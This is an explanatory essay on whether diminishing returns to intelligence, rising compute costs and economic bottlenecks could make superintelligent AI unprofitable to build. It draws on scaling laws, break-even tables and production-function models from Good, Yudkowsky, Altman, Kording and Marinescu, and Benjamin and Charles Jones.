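# Whether diminishing returns to intelligence could make superhuman AI not worth building

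## The argument and the terms it uses

AI developers have made their systems more capable largely by spending more, above all on compute, the computation used to train or run a model. Some intend to continue until they reach superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. A number of economists, AI researchers and commentators suspect that each further gain in intelligence costs more and is worth less than the one before. If so, developers might stop before reaching superintelligence because going further would not be profitable.

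The objection is about money. Someone who holds it can accept that superintelligence is physically possible, and even that it would be useful, and still expect that nobody will pay for the last stretch of the way. Its supporters tend to state only a part of it. The whole argument has four premises:

1. Beyond some level, added intelligence is worth less and less.
2. Each addition costs more than the one before.
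3. The cost of an addition overtakes its value before AI reaches superintelligence.
4. Developers decide whether to go on by comparing that cost with that value, and by nothing else.

The conclusion is that growth in AI capability stops short of superintelligence.

Different evidence bears on each premise. How fast added intelligence loses value depends on what else a task requires. Relevant evidence includes economic models of production, such as Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu's, in which physical work limits what intelligence can add. It also includes studies of how far anyone can predict elections or wars, comparisons of exceptional people with large groups of ordinary ones, and the record of what AI has done for science and business. The evidence for rising cost is what developers have paid for each step, meaning the gain in capability from a tenfold increase in compute. The claim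 that cost overtakes value is harder to test because it requires figures for both. The best evidence of developers' motives is what companies, investors and governments do when a project loses money or a rival is ahead.

The first premise alone does not establish the conclusion. The value of further gains in intelligence can fall and their cost can rise for a long time before the two meet, and they may not meet until well past superintelligence. Even a developer who has reached that point may have reasons to continue. Whether returns diminish, whether they fall below cost, and whether that would stop anyone are therefore separate questions.

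### Intelligence as an input

Economists analyse production in terms of inputs such as labour, land and capital. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in an October 2024 essay that people think about intelligence the same way and ask about its "marginal returns". The marginal return to intelligence is the extra output or money that comes from a small increase in a system's intelligence, with everything else held fixed. The economist Tyler Cowen reproduced Amodei's passage in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*.

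Amodei used the example of an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it has ten planes, each plane can fly five missions a day, and each pilot can fly three. The first sixteen pilots add three missions each. The seventeenth adds two, which brings the planes to their limit of fifty, and the eighteenth adds none. Yet the average for the eighteen pilots is almost 2.8 missions each. A commander who looked at the average would keep hiring, even though the marginal return had fallen to zero. Anyone who cites the large revenue of an existing AI model as proof that a smarter successor would be profitable makes the same mistake.

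The planes in this example are a bottleneck, a necessary part of a process that limits total output however good the other parts become. The phrase "with everything else held fixed" matters because if the air force got an eleventh plane, the eighteenth pilot would be worth three missions again. A low return to intelligence may therefore reflect a shortage of laboratories or machines, and people can build more of those. Amodei proposed looking for the inputs that become limiting when intelligence is very high. Cowen agreed with much of the essay but thought that human imperfections, institutions and laws would hold progress back more than Amodei expected.

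Diminishing returns are often confused with saturation. Returns diminish when each further unit of an input adds less than the one before, though it still adds something. Saturation is a stronger condition, in which total value approaches a finite limit however much of the input is added. If successive improvements to an AI system earn 100, 50, 33 and 25 million dollars, and the nth improvement always earns 100/n million, the gains shrink but the total eventually passes any finite sum. If the gains instead halve every time, from 100 million to 50, 25 and 12.5 million, the total never reaches 200 million. Both series begin with 100 and 50, which is one reason a slowdown in early data cannot establish a ceiling.

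François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI capabilities, has suggested something close to saturation, in remarks the economist Noah Smith quotes in a 2026 post on his newsletter Noahpinion. Chollet describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which changes little once the ball is nearly a sphere. He grants that even smart humans fall somewhat short of the bound, and that machines have other advantages such as speed and perfect recall, though he thinks people can get most of these from external tools. His claim is about intelligence itself, not the commercial value of improving it. Small improvements could still be worth a lot of money, since in some markets a slightly better product takes most of the business.

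Kevin Kelly's *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) argues that intelligence is many kinds of thinking bundled together and that nobody has a single measure for it. A squirrel remembers the location of several thousand acorns, which no human can do, and Kelly says no one can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus on one line. If he is right, "less and less value per unit of intelligence" is a loose expression, because returns that shrink on one scale may hold steady on another. Comparing cost with value avoids this problem, because a developer can estimate in money what a proposed model would add to earnings and what it would cost, without measuring its intelligence. This comparison is the break-even condition, under which the next increase in capability pays if the value it adds exceeds its cost.

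### Superhuman AI and superintelligence

Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best humans at a stated task or set of tasks. This definition is broad enough that a pocket calculator meets it for arithmetic. By 2026 AI also met it in parts of mathematics previously limited to a few specialists. Smith's examples include an AI model's disproof of the Jacobian Conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. Developers have already built narrow superhuman AI and found it worth building. People still disagree about how many domains it will cover and how much further it will go.

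Smith holds that artificial superintelligence is already here. He quotes Clifford Sosin, who proposes a test in which you talk for an hour to Fable 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, then to your ten smartest friends, and ask which was smarter. Under the definition given at the start, superintelligence has not arrived, because Smith allows that people still do better than machines at some mental tasks. He adds that these advantages tend to vanish almost as soon as anyone identifies them.

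AI skills develop unevenly, which affects the economics of building superhuman AI. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, observed that if an AI's abilities grow at different rates, it will be far beyond humans in many of them by the time it has every human skill. Developers will therefore build systems that are superhuman at many things before they reach superintelligence, and customers will buy some of these systems. This gives developers income along the way and makes a general stop at about the human level less likely than the phrase "human-level AI" suggests.

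Smith and Sosin are puzzled that so little has changed. By Smith's account, productivity growth in mid-2026 was decent but unremarkable, and most people were still doing the same jobs. Ruxandra Teslo, another writer he cites, attributes this to bottlenecks such as governance. A different explanation is Chollet's hypothesis that intelligence itself has little room left to improve. Either would appear in the data as a low marginal return, but they lead to different forecasts because governments can reform a slow approval process but not a mathematical limit. A third possibility is that firms need years to reorganise around a new technology, in which case we can learn little about either explanation from the present figures.

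### Where the argument came from

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, supposed in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought one with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but that only "a further small percentage increase in cost" would then bring engineers to "the baby Newton and better". They could teach that machine how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. On this view, the cost of added intelligence falls at the point where it rises in the four-premise argument, because intelligence can be used to make intelligence cheaper.

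Good thought the whole project would be "cheap at the price" and guessed that it would happen in 1978. He based his overall cost estimate on the number of neurons in the human cortex, but he gave no calculation for the small percentage, although much depends on it. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but he considered the possibility that it did. In that case, he wrote, machines with a little intelligence and an immense memory would still transform research and trading. In a note he suggested that a brain, like a business, might become impossible to organise above a certain size, though he preferred other explanations of why people are not cleverer.

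Good's better-known 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, has a section on the value of such machines and is the source of the term "intelligence explosion". Good reasoned that a machine able to surpass any person at every intellectual activity would also surpass people at designing machines, and so would produce still better ones.

Good called the explosion unquestionable. Half a century later, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also expected one, but treated its size as an open problem in economics. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more mental work an AI gets back when it puts its mental work into improving its own hardware and algorithms. He illustrated the question with a nuclear pile, where each neutron produces an average of k more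 neutrons. The reaction grows if k is above one and dies away if it is below one.

Yudkowsky called the case of k below one the "intelligence fizzle". In this case the easy discoveries come first, and an AI that invests an amount of work w in improving itself gets a return that grows only as the logarithm of w. If w is a million units, the return is 6, using base-ten logarithms. If the AI adds those 6 units to its effort and tries again, the return is 6.0000026, and further rounds barely increase it. Yudkowsky also described the commercial consequences, which makes this an early version of the argument with nearly all its parts. Engineers in this scenario can build an AI equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million copies achieve only logarithmically more than one, and humans cost less. Faster chips add so little that Intel loses the incentive to build factories.

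His case against the fizzle drew on human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so cognitive gains do not seem to require exponentially more effort. He admitted that this was a great oversimplification, and evolutionary time is in any case a poor guide to the price of computing. He was also asking about returns in the form of more intelligence, whereas a company needs money. An AI whose self-improvement fizzled could still earn enough from customers to pay for a bigger successor.

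Kelly gave several arguments against an intelligence explosion. One was that temperature, space and speed all have limits, so intelligence presumably has one too, and he asked what evidence there was "that the limit is not us". This is a weak argument that the limit is near the human level, because a finite limit could still be far above it, and the mathematical results of 2026 show that some improvement on the best humans is possible in at least one field. His criticism of "thinkism", his term for the belief that only a shortage of thinking holds progress back, is more persuasive. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and experiments on living cells can't run faster than the cells do. Kelly accepted that AI could speed up science, but he held that thinking is only part of the work.

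Kelly reported that the futurist Ray Kurzweil told him each additional level of machine intelligence takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms. Kelly took this as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil didn't see it as an obstacle, because the resources were also growing exponentially, and he kept to his forecast of human-level AI by 2029. Both accepted that each level takes more resources than the last, but they disagreed about whether those resources would grow fast enough, which is much of what the two sides disagree about today.

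Another objection compares the cost of AI with the cost of a person. Kelly remarked that the closer engineers come to copying brain tissue, the more sense it makes to produce a human, which takes nine months. The forum essay *Artificial general intelligence is here and it's useless* counts about 7.7 billion general intelligences already alive, most of them available for less than two dollars an hour. Such comparisons may be a reason not to build a machine that merely equals a person, but they are a weaker reason not to build one that does what no person can. Smith adds that they overlook supply, because the number of human minds depends on birth rates, while a firm that wants more artificial ones can build another data centre. He concludes that AI could raise productivity a great deal even if no single system became much smarter than a clever human.

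Another version of the argument, made in online discussion, is that each stage on the way to superintelligence must support a business that can afford the next. If the money runs out before then, perhaps because returns fall off or training data is exhausted, superintelligence would not be built, however valuable it would be. This would hold even if it could raise world economic growth to 30 percent a year. The analogy is with biology, where an animal might thrive in a habitat yet never evolve there because some intermediate form could not survive. One guess put the sticking point at about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but developers have since gone well beyond it.

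That failed guess does not refute the general idea, which requires only one unprofitable stage somewhere along the path. But the biological analogy is incomplete, because investors regularly fund companies at a loss when they expect a later product to repay them, while natural selection cannot preserve an unfit form for the sake of its descendants. An unprofitable stage would block the path only if its losses were larger or lasted longer than any investor would accept.

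## When a costlier step in intelligence still pays

What a developer earns from its spending depends on how intelligence rises with compute and how value rises with intelligence. "Diminishing returns" could describe either relationship, so people often use evidence about one to settle a dispute about the other. A company may get less and less intelligence for each extra dollar and still earn more from each step in intelligence, if customers will pay enough for a small improvement.

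### From compute to intelligence

A language model first learns to predict text, a stage that developers call pretraining. They track its progress by its loss, also called log-perplexity. To calculate the loss, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each correct word in a text, given the words before it, and average the results. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate", where the model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the right word a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

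Weng explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026) that a model's loss falls predictably, following a power law, as developers add compute, data and model size. The loss is proportional to C^(−k), where C is compute and k is a small number. If k is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent. Another tenfold increase takes 11 percent off what remains, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Researchers usually plot this relationship on two logarithmic axes, where it forms a straight line. The philosopher Toby Ord warns in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* that such charts make it hard to see how severely the returns diminish.

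However, a post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that users care about what a model can do rather than its loss, and that no known law governs when greater scale will bring new abilities. A small change in accuracy can also make a large difference to usefulness. For example, if a single mistake ruins a task, a model that gets each action right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing a task of 69 actions. At 99.9 percent, it has an even chance of completing one of 693 actions.

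Akshit Sinha and colleagues reported in a 2025 preprint that the length of task models could complete grew almost in proportion to the models' size, even though returns to scale might shrink on single-step tasks. The website ChatGPT Is Eating the World summarised the preprint in *Paper on The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). The result concerns ability rather than income, and a task ten times as long is not necessarily worth ten times as much.

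### Altman's three observations

In a February 2025 blog post, *Three Observations*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. He called the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence "super-exponential in nature", so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

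If intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute, returns diminish. With a base-ten logarithm, starting from 1 unit of compute, raising intelligence by one point takes 9 more units, the next point takes 90 more, and the one after that takes 900. Altman therefore accepts that each point takes more compute than the last. He expects investment to continue because he thinks the value of intelligence will rise faster than the compute required.

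As evidence that costs are falling, he cites the price per token, the fragment of text by which developers charge, which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That is even faster than the rate he states as a rule. But the price doesn't directly measure developers' costs, and it applies to running a model, whereas training may be the largest expense of a new step in intelligence.

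Altman gives no evidence for his claim about socioeconomic value. He asks readers to imagine a million AI agents working as junior software engineers, and then similar agents in every field of knowledge work. He also runs a company that benefits when investors believe him. Even if he is right, "socioeconomic value" includes benefits to all of society, and a developer can recover its costs only from the part it captures as revenue. Altman compares AI to the transistor, whose benefits spread so widely that people hardly think about the companies that make it. AI could likewise transform the world without earning its developers enough to pay for the next step in intelligence.

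### The break-even condition

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute multiplies value by a factor g. After n steps compute has grown by 10^n and value by g^n. Writing C for compute as a multiple of its starting amount and V₀ for the starting value, this gives

V = V₀ × C^(log₁₀ g)

When g is 10, the exponent is 1 and value grows in proportion to compute. When g is 20, the exponent is 1.3, so value grows faster than cost, and once one step pays for itself, every later step does too. When g is 3, the exponent is 0.48, so value grows slightly more slowly than the square root of compute, and cost must eventually overtake value if the price of compute stays the same.

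The table below shows the last case with invented numbers, in millions of dollars. The starting value is 100 and the starting cost is 1.

| Step | Total cost | Added cost | Total value | Added value | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 300 | 200 | +191 |
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 900 | 600 | +510 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 900 | 2,700 | 1,800 | +900 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 8,100 | 5,400 | −3,600 |

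The fourth step loses money, even though added value triples with every step. A company that watched only its sales would see them accelerate right up to the step that lost money. Returns diminish only relative to cost. Each extra dollar spent brings in about $22 on the first step, $6.70 on the second, $2 on the third and 60 cents on the fourth.

Now suppose engineers find ways to get the same results with a third of the compute. The fourth step then costs 3,000 instead of 9,000 and still adds 5,400, so it is worth taking. The fifth would cost 30,000 and add 16,200, so it isn't worthwhile until costs fall by a further 46%. After that, each step requires costs to fall by another factor of 10/g, or about 3.3. If efficiency triples every year, a new step becomes worthwhile roughly every thirteen months. If it improves tenfold every year, the interval is about six months. In this model, diminishing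 returns delay each step but don't rule it out, and development stops only if efficiency stops improving.

Falling costs can also be a reason to wait. A developer with no rivals might put off a step that already pays, because the same step will be cheaper in a year.

The stopping point is more sensitive to g than to the size of the market. Making the market ten times larger, by raising the starting value from 100 to 1,000, would move the last profitable step at the original costs from the third to the fifth. Raising g from 3 to 5 with the starting value still at 100 would move it to the sixth.

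The factor g may not stay constant. A bottleneck would make it fall as capability rises. Altman's "super-exponential" means that it rises, because exponential growth would multiply value by the same factor at every step. But if g rose from 3 to 4 to 5 and then levelled off, there would still be a point beyond which another step wasn't worth its cost. For his conclusion to hold over the long run, g has to exceed 10, or efficiency gains have to keep making up the difference.

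### Why intelligence has no natural unit

Kelly's point that nobody has a single measure of intelligence also applies to the scores researchers give AI models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, contrasts AI capability with temperature, where the gap between 10 and 11 degrees Celsius equals the gap between 30 and 31. Existing tests can usually rank two AI models correctly, but they cannot measure how much better one is than the other.

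Lewis compares two popular measures of AI progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, somewhat like IQ. The time horizon, from the evaluator METR, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Progress looks fairly linear on the index and exponential on the time horizon. Lewis argues that both show essentially the same trend on different vertical scales, because the logarithm of the time horizon closely tracks the index.

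Taking the time horizon at face value gives strange results. A post in the newsletter Understanding AI notes that GPT-2 could manage tasks of about two seconds and GPT-5 tasks of about three hours, which makes the later model's tasks 5,400 times "harder". Lewis points out that, by the same reckoning, Anthropic's update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined, since the time horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719. If you count doublings instead, the update is worth about 1.3 and the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-5 about 12.

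This kind of choice can reverse a conclusion about returns. Suppose the starting model in the table and its first three successors can handle tasks of 1, 4, 16 and 64 minutes, and their values are 100, 300, 900 and 2,700. Each extra minute of ability is worth 67 on the first step, 50 on the second and 38 on the third. But each step also doubles the task length twice, and each doubling is worth 100 on the first step, 300 on the second and 900 on the third. An analyst would therefore report falling returns to intelligence when counting minutes and rising returns when counting doublings. The facts are the same either way, including that the three steps cost 9, 90 and 900 and that all of them pay.

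Altman's claims depend on the unit used to measure intelligence in the same way. If you define intelligence as the logarithm of compute, his statement about resources is true by definition, and only his statement about value could be false. On some other scale, both statements might be false even though every step would be just as profitable.

Prediction loss is a more precise measure, and Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use it to compare their progress. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. That stage can make a large difference. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica,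 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

Lewis considers money the least bad measure. What customers will pay for an upgrade shows how much it is worth to them, though not how much more intelligent the model has become. The measure is still flawed, since developers may subsidise their customers, and investors may fund companies that spend the money on the investors' products.

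### Flat stretches

The table assumes that value rises smoothly, but it may come in jumps. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote in January that two models from the previous November, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, had felt like an inflection point. He said they were only incrementally better than earlier models, yet many much harder coding problems had suddenly become solvable. This was an impression, not a measurement, but if he was right, an estimate of g from the models just before November would have been too low.

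Jumps in revenue create a problem for funding. Suppose the fourth step costs 9,000 but brings in only 500, because the model is still slightly too unreliable to work alone. The fifth step costs 90,000, makes the model reliable enough, and brings in 200,000. Together the two steps cost 99,000 and bring in 200,500. A developer who judges each step separately stops after the third and never learns that the fifth would have more than paid for both.

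A developer who looks further ahead has to persuade investors that the jump is coming. If nobody can tell until both steps are complete, and the fifth adds nothing if the jump doesn't come, the bet is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 49 percent. But if the developer can tell after the fourth step whether the fifth will work, it risks only the 8,500 it loses on the fourth, and a chance of 8 percent is enough. The danger of a flat stretch therefore depends heavily on how well developers can forecast. They can forecast a model's loss quite well, but they are much less able to forecast new abilities.

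In November 2024 many people thought such a stretch had begun. Bloomberg reported that an OpenAI model known internally as Orion had missed its performance target and that three leading companies were getting diminishing returns from expensive new models. The economist Scott Sumner quoted the report in Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*. He had expected something similar, reasoning that a person who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks would not know even twice as much after reading a hundred more.

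Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied in the comments that this was true but already known. Returns had diminished from the start, and developers had planned their models using the power laws that described the decline. Gwern added that computing in general had the same history. Programmers now use more computation on trivial decorations than engineers once used to reach the moon, yet computers have only become more important. In *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, Gwern says the phrase should mean results worse than the known power laws predict. By this definition, an 11 percent improvement from ten times the compute does not count as diminishing returns if the law predicted 11 percent.

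Gwern also listed several things the rumours might mean. The training run might have failed, or the new model might have used only about ten times the compute of GPT-4, when earlier generations had increased compute a hundredfold. The model might predict text as well as expected but do no better on benchmarks, or it might do better on benchmarks without users caring. A failed run or a small increase in compute would reveal little about the value of intelligence, but users' indifference to a better model would be direct evidence that the value of intelligence had stopped rising.

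OpenAI's later figures give some support to the explanation that compute had not grown enough. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of the company's models on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the slow period to OpenAI failing to scale up pretraining for two years, and the rapid fall to the company catching up. If so, the power law never broke down. The published chart plots loss against date, so it cannot confirm this, and Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training compute. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that but accepts that it is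 possible.

Funding continued through the slow period because the products kept improving. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining at OpenAI barely advanced in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all the progress came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar point in December 2024 (quoted in Willison 2024). He granted that larger models were gaining less on difficult benchmarks, but said that developers could now also scale the compute a model uses after training. Investors have yet to face a long period in which products stop becoming more valuable.

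## Bottlenecks that limit what intelligence can add

Economists who expect the value of AI to level off usually point to bottlenecks. The air force with ten planes was an extreme case, since its eighteenth pilot had nothing to fly. Most shortages are milder. A hospital without enough beds can treat more patients, up to a point, by scheduling them better, so an AI that schedules well has some value there. The better intelligence can substitute for whatever is scarce, the more slowly a bottleneck lowers g, the growth in value from a tenfold increase in compute.

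Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is below one, the inputs are complements and the scarcer one limits output, and if it is above one, they are substitutes.

### How a fixed input creates a ceiling

Take an economy with two equally important inputs, physical work P and intelligence I. A production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) gives its output as

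Y = (½P^ρ + ½I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ equals 1 − 1/σ and σ is the elasticity. With an elasticity of one half, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 2 / (1/P + 1/I)

Suppose P stays at 1. As intelligence grows, 1/I shrinks towards zero, so output approaches 2 but never passes it. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½ and output is (½√P + ½√I)², which keeps growing with intelligence even though P does not change. With an elasticity of exactly 1, output is √(P × I).

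| Intelligence | Output, elasticity ½ | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

Returns diminish in all three cases, but output levels off only when the inputs are complements. When the elasticity is 2, an extra unit of intelligence always adds at least a quarter of a unit of output, so buying more is always worthwhile if intelligence is cheap enough.

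The ceiling also moves with the physical input. If P doubles, the ceiling for complements rises from 2 to 4.

### Kording and Marinescu's two sectors

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply this kind of function to a whole economy. Their physical sector includes all work that has to happen in person, even work that takes a lot of thought, such as surgery, classroom teaching and courtroom advocacy. Their intelligence sector includes all work that people could do remotely. They borrow the idea of an effector from robotics. An effector, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel, changes the world, and intelligence directs the effector. Better direction reduces waste, but once no waste remains, more intelligence cannot improve the result. Kording's *Intelligence saturation* gives the example of a baseball player who would still miss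 some balls with an infinitely smart brain, because his arms can move only so fast.

They set the elasticity of substitution between the intelligence and physical sectors at 0.6, which makes the two complements. Nobody has measured how easily intelligence replaces physical work, so they took the figure from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in US manufacturing. They reasoned that capital is more like a physical input and labour more like intelligence. The analogy is loose, because by their own count about 30 percent of workers do physical jobs, and software is a form of capital. Kording says that everything depends on this number and that researchers should be measuring it.

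Even among complements, the ceiling on output varies enormously with the elasticity and the weight of the physical sector. Kording and Marinescu set that weight at 0.2 to illustrate a pattern in wages. With that weight, and both inputs starting at 1 as in the table, infinite intelligence would multiply output by 5 at an elasticity of 0.5 (the lowest they try), by about 11 at 0.6, and by nearly two million at 0.9 (the highest they try for complements). Output can therefore have a ceiling and still have room for any growth that anyone has forecast.

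The ceiling disappears when the elasticity is above one. Kording and Marinescu also simulate an elasticity of 1.33, with the stock of AI doubling every two years. In that simulation, wages fall as AI takes over the intelligence sector, then rise as long as the stock of AI keeps growing. When the elasticity is 0.6, wages level off instead, and further investment in AI eventually returns nothing.

That conclusion holds only while the physical input stays fixed. Kording and Marinescu treat it as nearly fixed because it grows so slowly compared with AI. The price of using AI for a given task halves about every six months, while the price of the average industrial robot took thirty years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000. US capital as a whole grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024. If physical output grew at that rate, the ceiling would double about every 21 years. They also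 expect that once physical capital becomes the scarce input, its returns would rise and investors would build more of it.

### Benjamin Jones's model of research

Research can raise a ceiling by producing better robots and cheaper energy, but it has bottlenecks of its own. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones models research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The speed of progress depends on the share of tasks that machines perform, their productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks, which is set by a parameter θ that plays the same role as ρ above. In the model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make the fastest progress.

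When θ is −1, the tasks behave like successive stages of a project, and the total time is the sum of the time each stage takes. Suppose a project takes 36 months, and machine tasks account for a third of the budget. If the laboratory has divided its money optimally, those tasks also account for a third of the time. Jones uses one third because labour makes up about two thirds of research spending in US and OECD statistics.

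If the machines become infinitely productive, their 12 months of work take no time, which leaves 24 months. The laboratory can also spend its whole budget on people, so it employs 1.5 times as many, and they finish the remaining work in 16 months. Progress is 36/16, or 2.25, times as fast. In general, if a share s of the budget originally went to tasks that now take no time or money, the speed-up is 1/(1 − s)².

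| Tasks that become effortless | Share of original budget | Months the project now takes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of machine tasks | 1/6 | 25 | 1.44 |
| All machine tasks | 1/3 | 16 | 2.25 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 9 | 4 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 14/15 | 0.16 | 225 |

The speed-up from making machines better at the tasks they already do quickly approaches a limit. If machines become ten times as productive at those tasks, progress is 1.7 times as fast. A hundredfold improvement makes it 2.0 times as fast, and a thousandfold improvement 2.2 times. Taking over new tasks speeds up progress far more. Jones calculates that even unlimited intelligence could not make progress ten times as fast unless AI took over about half of human research tasks. If it took over all of them, there would be no limit to the speed-up.

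The limit of 225 depends on every telescope, centrifuge and laboratory building also becoming infinitely productive. If AI instead takes over 90 percent of human tasks but only half of machine tasks, the same formula gives a limit of about 18.

Jones has better evidence for his bottleneck parameter than Kording and Marinescu have for theirs. In 2019 he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and got about −1 for the median field. But they estimated it by comparing teams of people, and machines might combine differently. Jones also points out that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists do not understand the economy millions of times better. He expects the parameters to differ between fields, with much larger gains in pure mathematics or software design than in drug development, where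 experiments make up more of the work.

Even the smallest speed-up in the table would greatly raise living standards if it lasted. Jones considers a rise in annual productivity growth from 1.8 percent to 2.6 percent, a factor of 1.44. After 150 years, living standards would be about 47 times as high as today, compared with 15 times at the old rate. He doubts the full effect would last, because ideas seem to get harder to find as a field advances. He also warns of a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the whole economy.

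### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, study the whole US economy with a similar model. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the bottlenecks weak links. Their first exercise makes some group of tasks infinitely productive and leaves the output of every other task unchanged. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

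(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, infinite software would therefore make the country about 2 percent richer. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, the gain would be under 1 percent. If the people and equipment now producing software moved to other work, as money does in Benjamin Jones's laboratory, the gain at an elasticity of one half would be about 4 percent.

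Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does half of all paid work, or a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. At an elasticity of 0.3, the formula gives a gain of about 19 percent, which they report as 18. A later article by Charles Jones, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), also gives 19 percent, but for replacing cognitive labour that makes up half of all inputs. That matches an elasticity of 0.2. At 0.3 the gain would be 35 percent, and at 0.5 output would double, so the modest forecast depends on a low elasticity as much as on the existence of weak links.

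Jones and Tonetti cite computers' share of income as evidence for a low elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but computers' share of income in US private business fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have bought so much more of it as it got cheaper that its share would have risen.

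These calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed, but Jones and Tonetti's own history suggests that most gains come from automating new tasks. They estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the old ones, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. The estimate is fragile because they relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks businesses had automated in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's figure, the minimum gap between the progress of machines and that of people almost disappears.

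To simulate the future, they let automation spread, including to research, so that automation and new ideas speed each other up. In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of past automation. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. They call these numbers preliminary, and in slides from May 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones raises the growth rate in the second simulation to 13 percent by 2040.

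Long-run growth depends on whether AI can do the last few tasks. Growth explodes if AI can do every task, but if it can never do 3 percent of them, growth eventually drops to about half a percent a year, the rate at which people get better at their work. In the slower simulation, the two paths look the same for 75 years, so observers couldn't use growth figures from that period to tell which path they were on.

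### What a 2 percent gain is worth

Charles Jones says in his presentation slides that the US would be "just 2% richer with infinite software". He also equates a third of one percent of US GDP with $100 billion, which implies a GDP of about $30 trillion, so a 2 percent gain would be worth about $600 billion a year. The technology site Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were on course for about $725 billion in combined capital spending that year. Even a 2 percent gain would repay spending on that scale in little more than a year, if the companies could collect all of it.

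The lowest limit in Benjamin Jones's model is a 1.44-fold speed-up in research, which would be worth about $400 billion a year in the US. Progress in the model rises in proportion to the research budget, so laboratories would have to spend 44 percent more to get the same speed-up. Jones puts research at roughly 3 percent of the economy, or $900 billion a year for the US, and 44 percent of that is about $400 billion.

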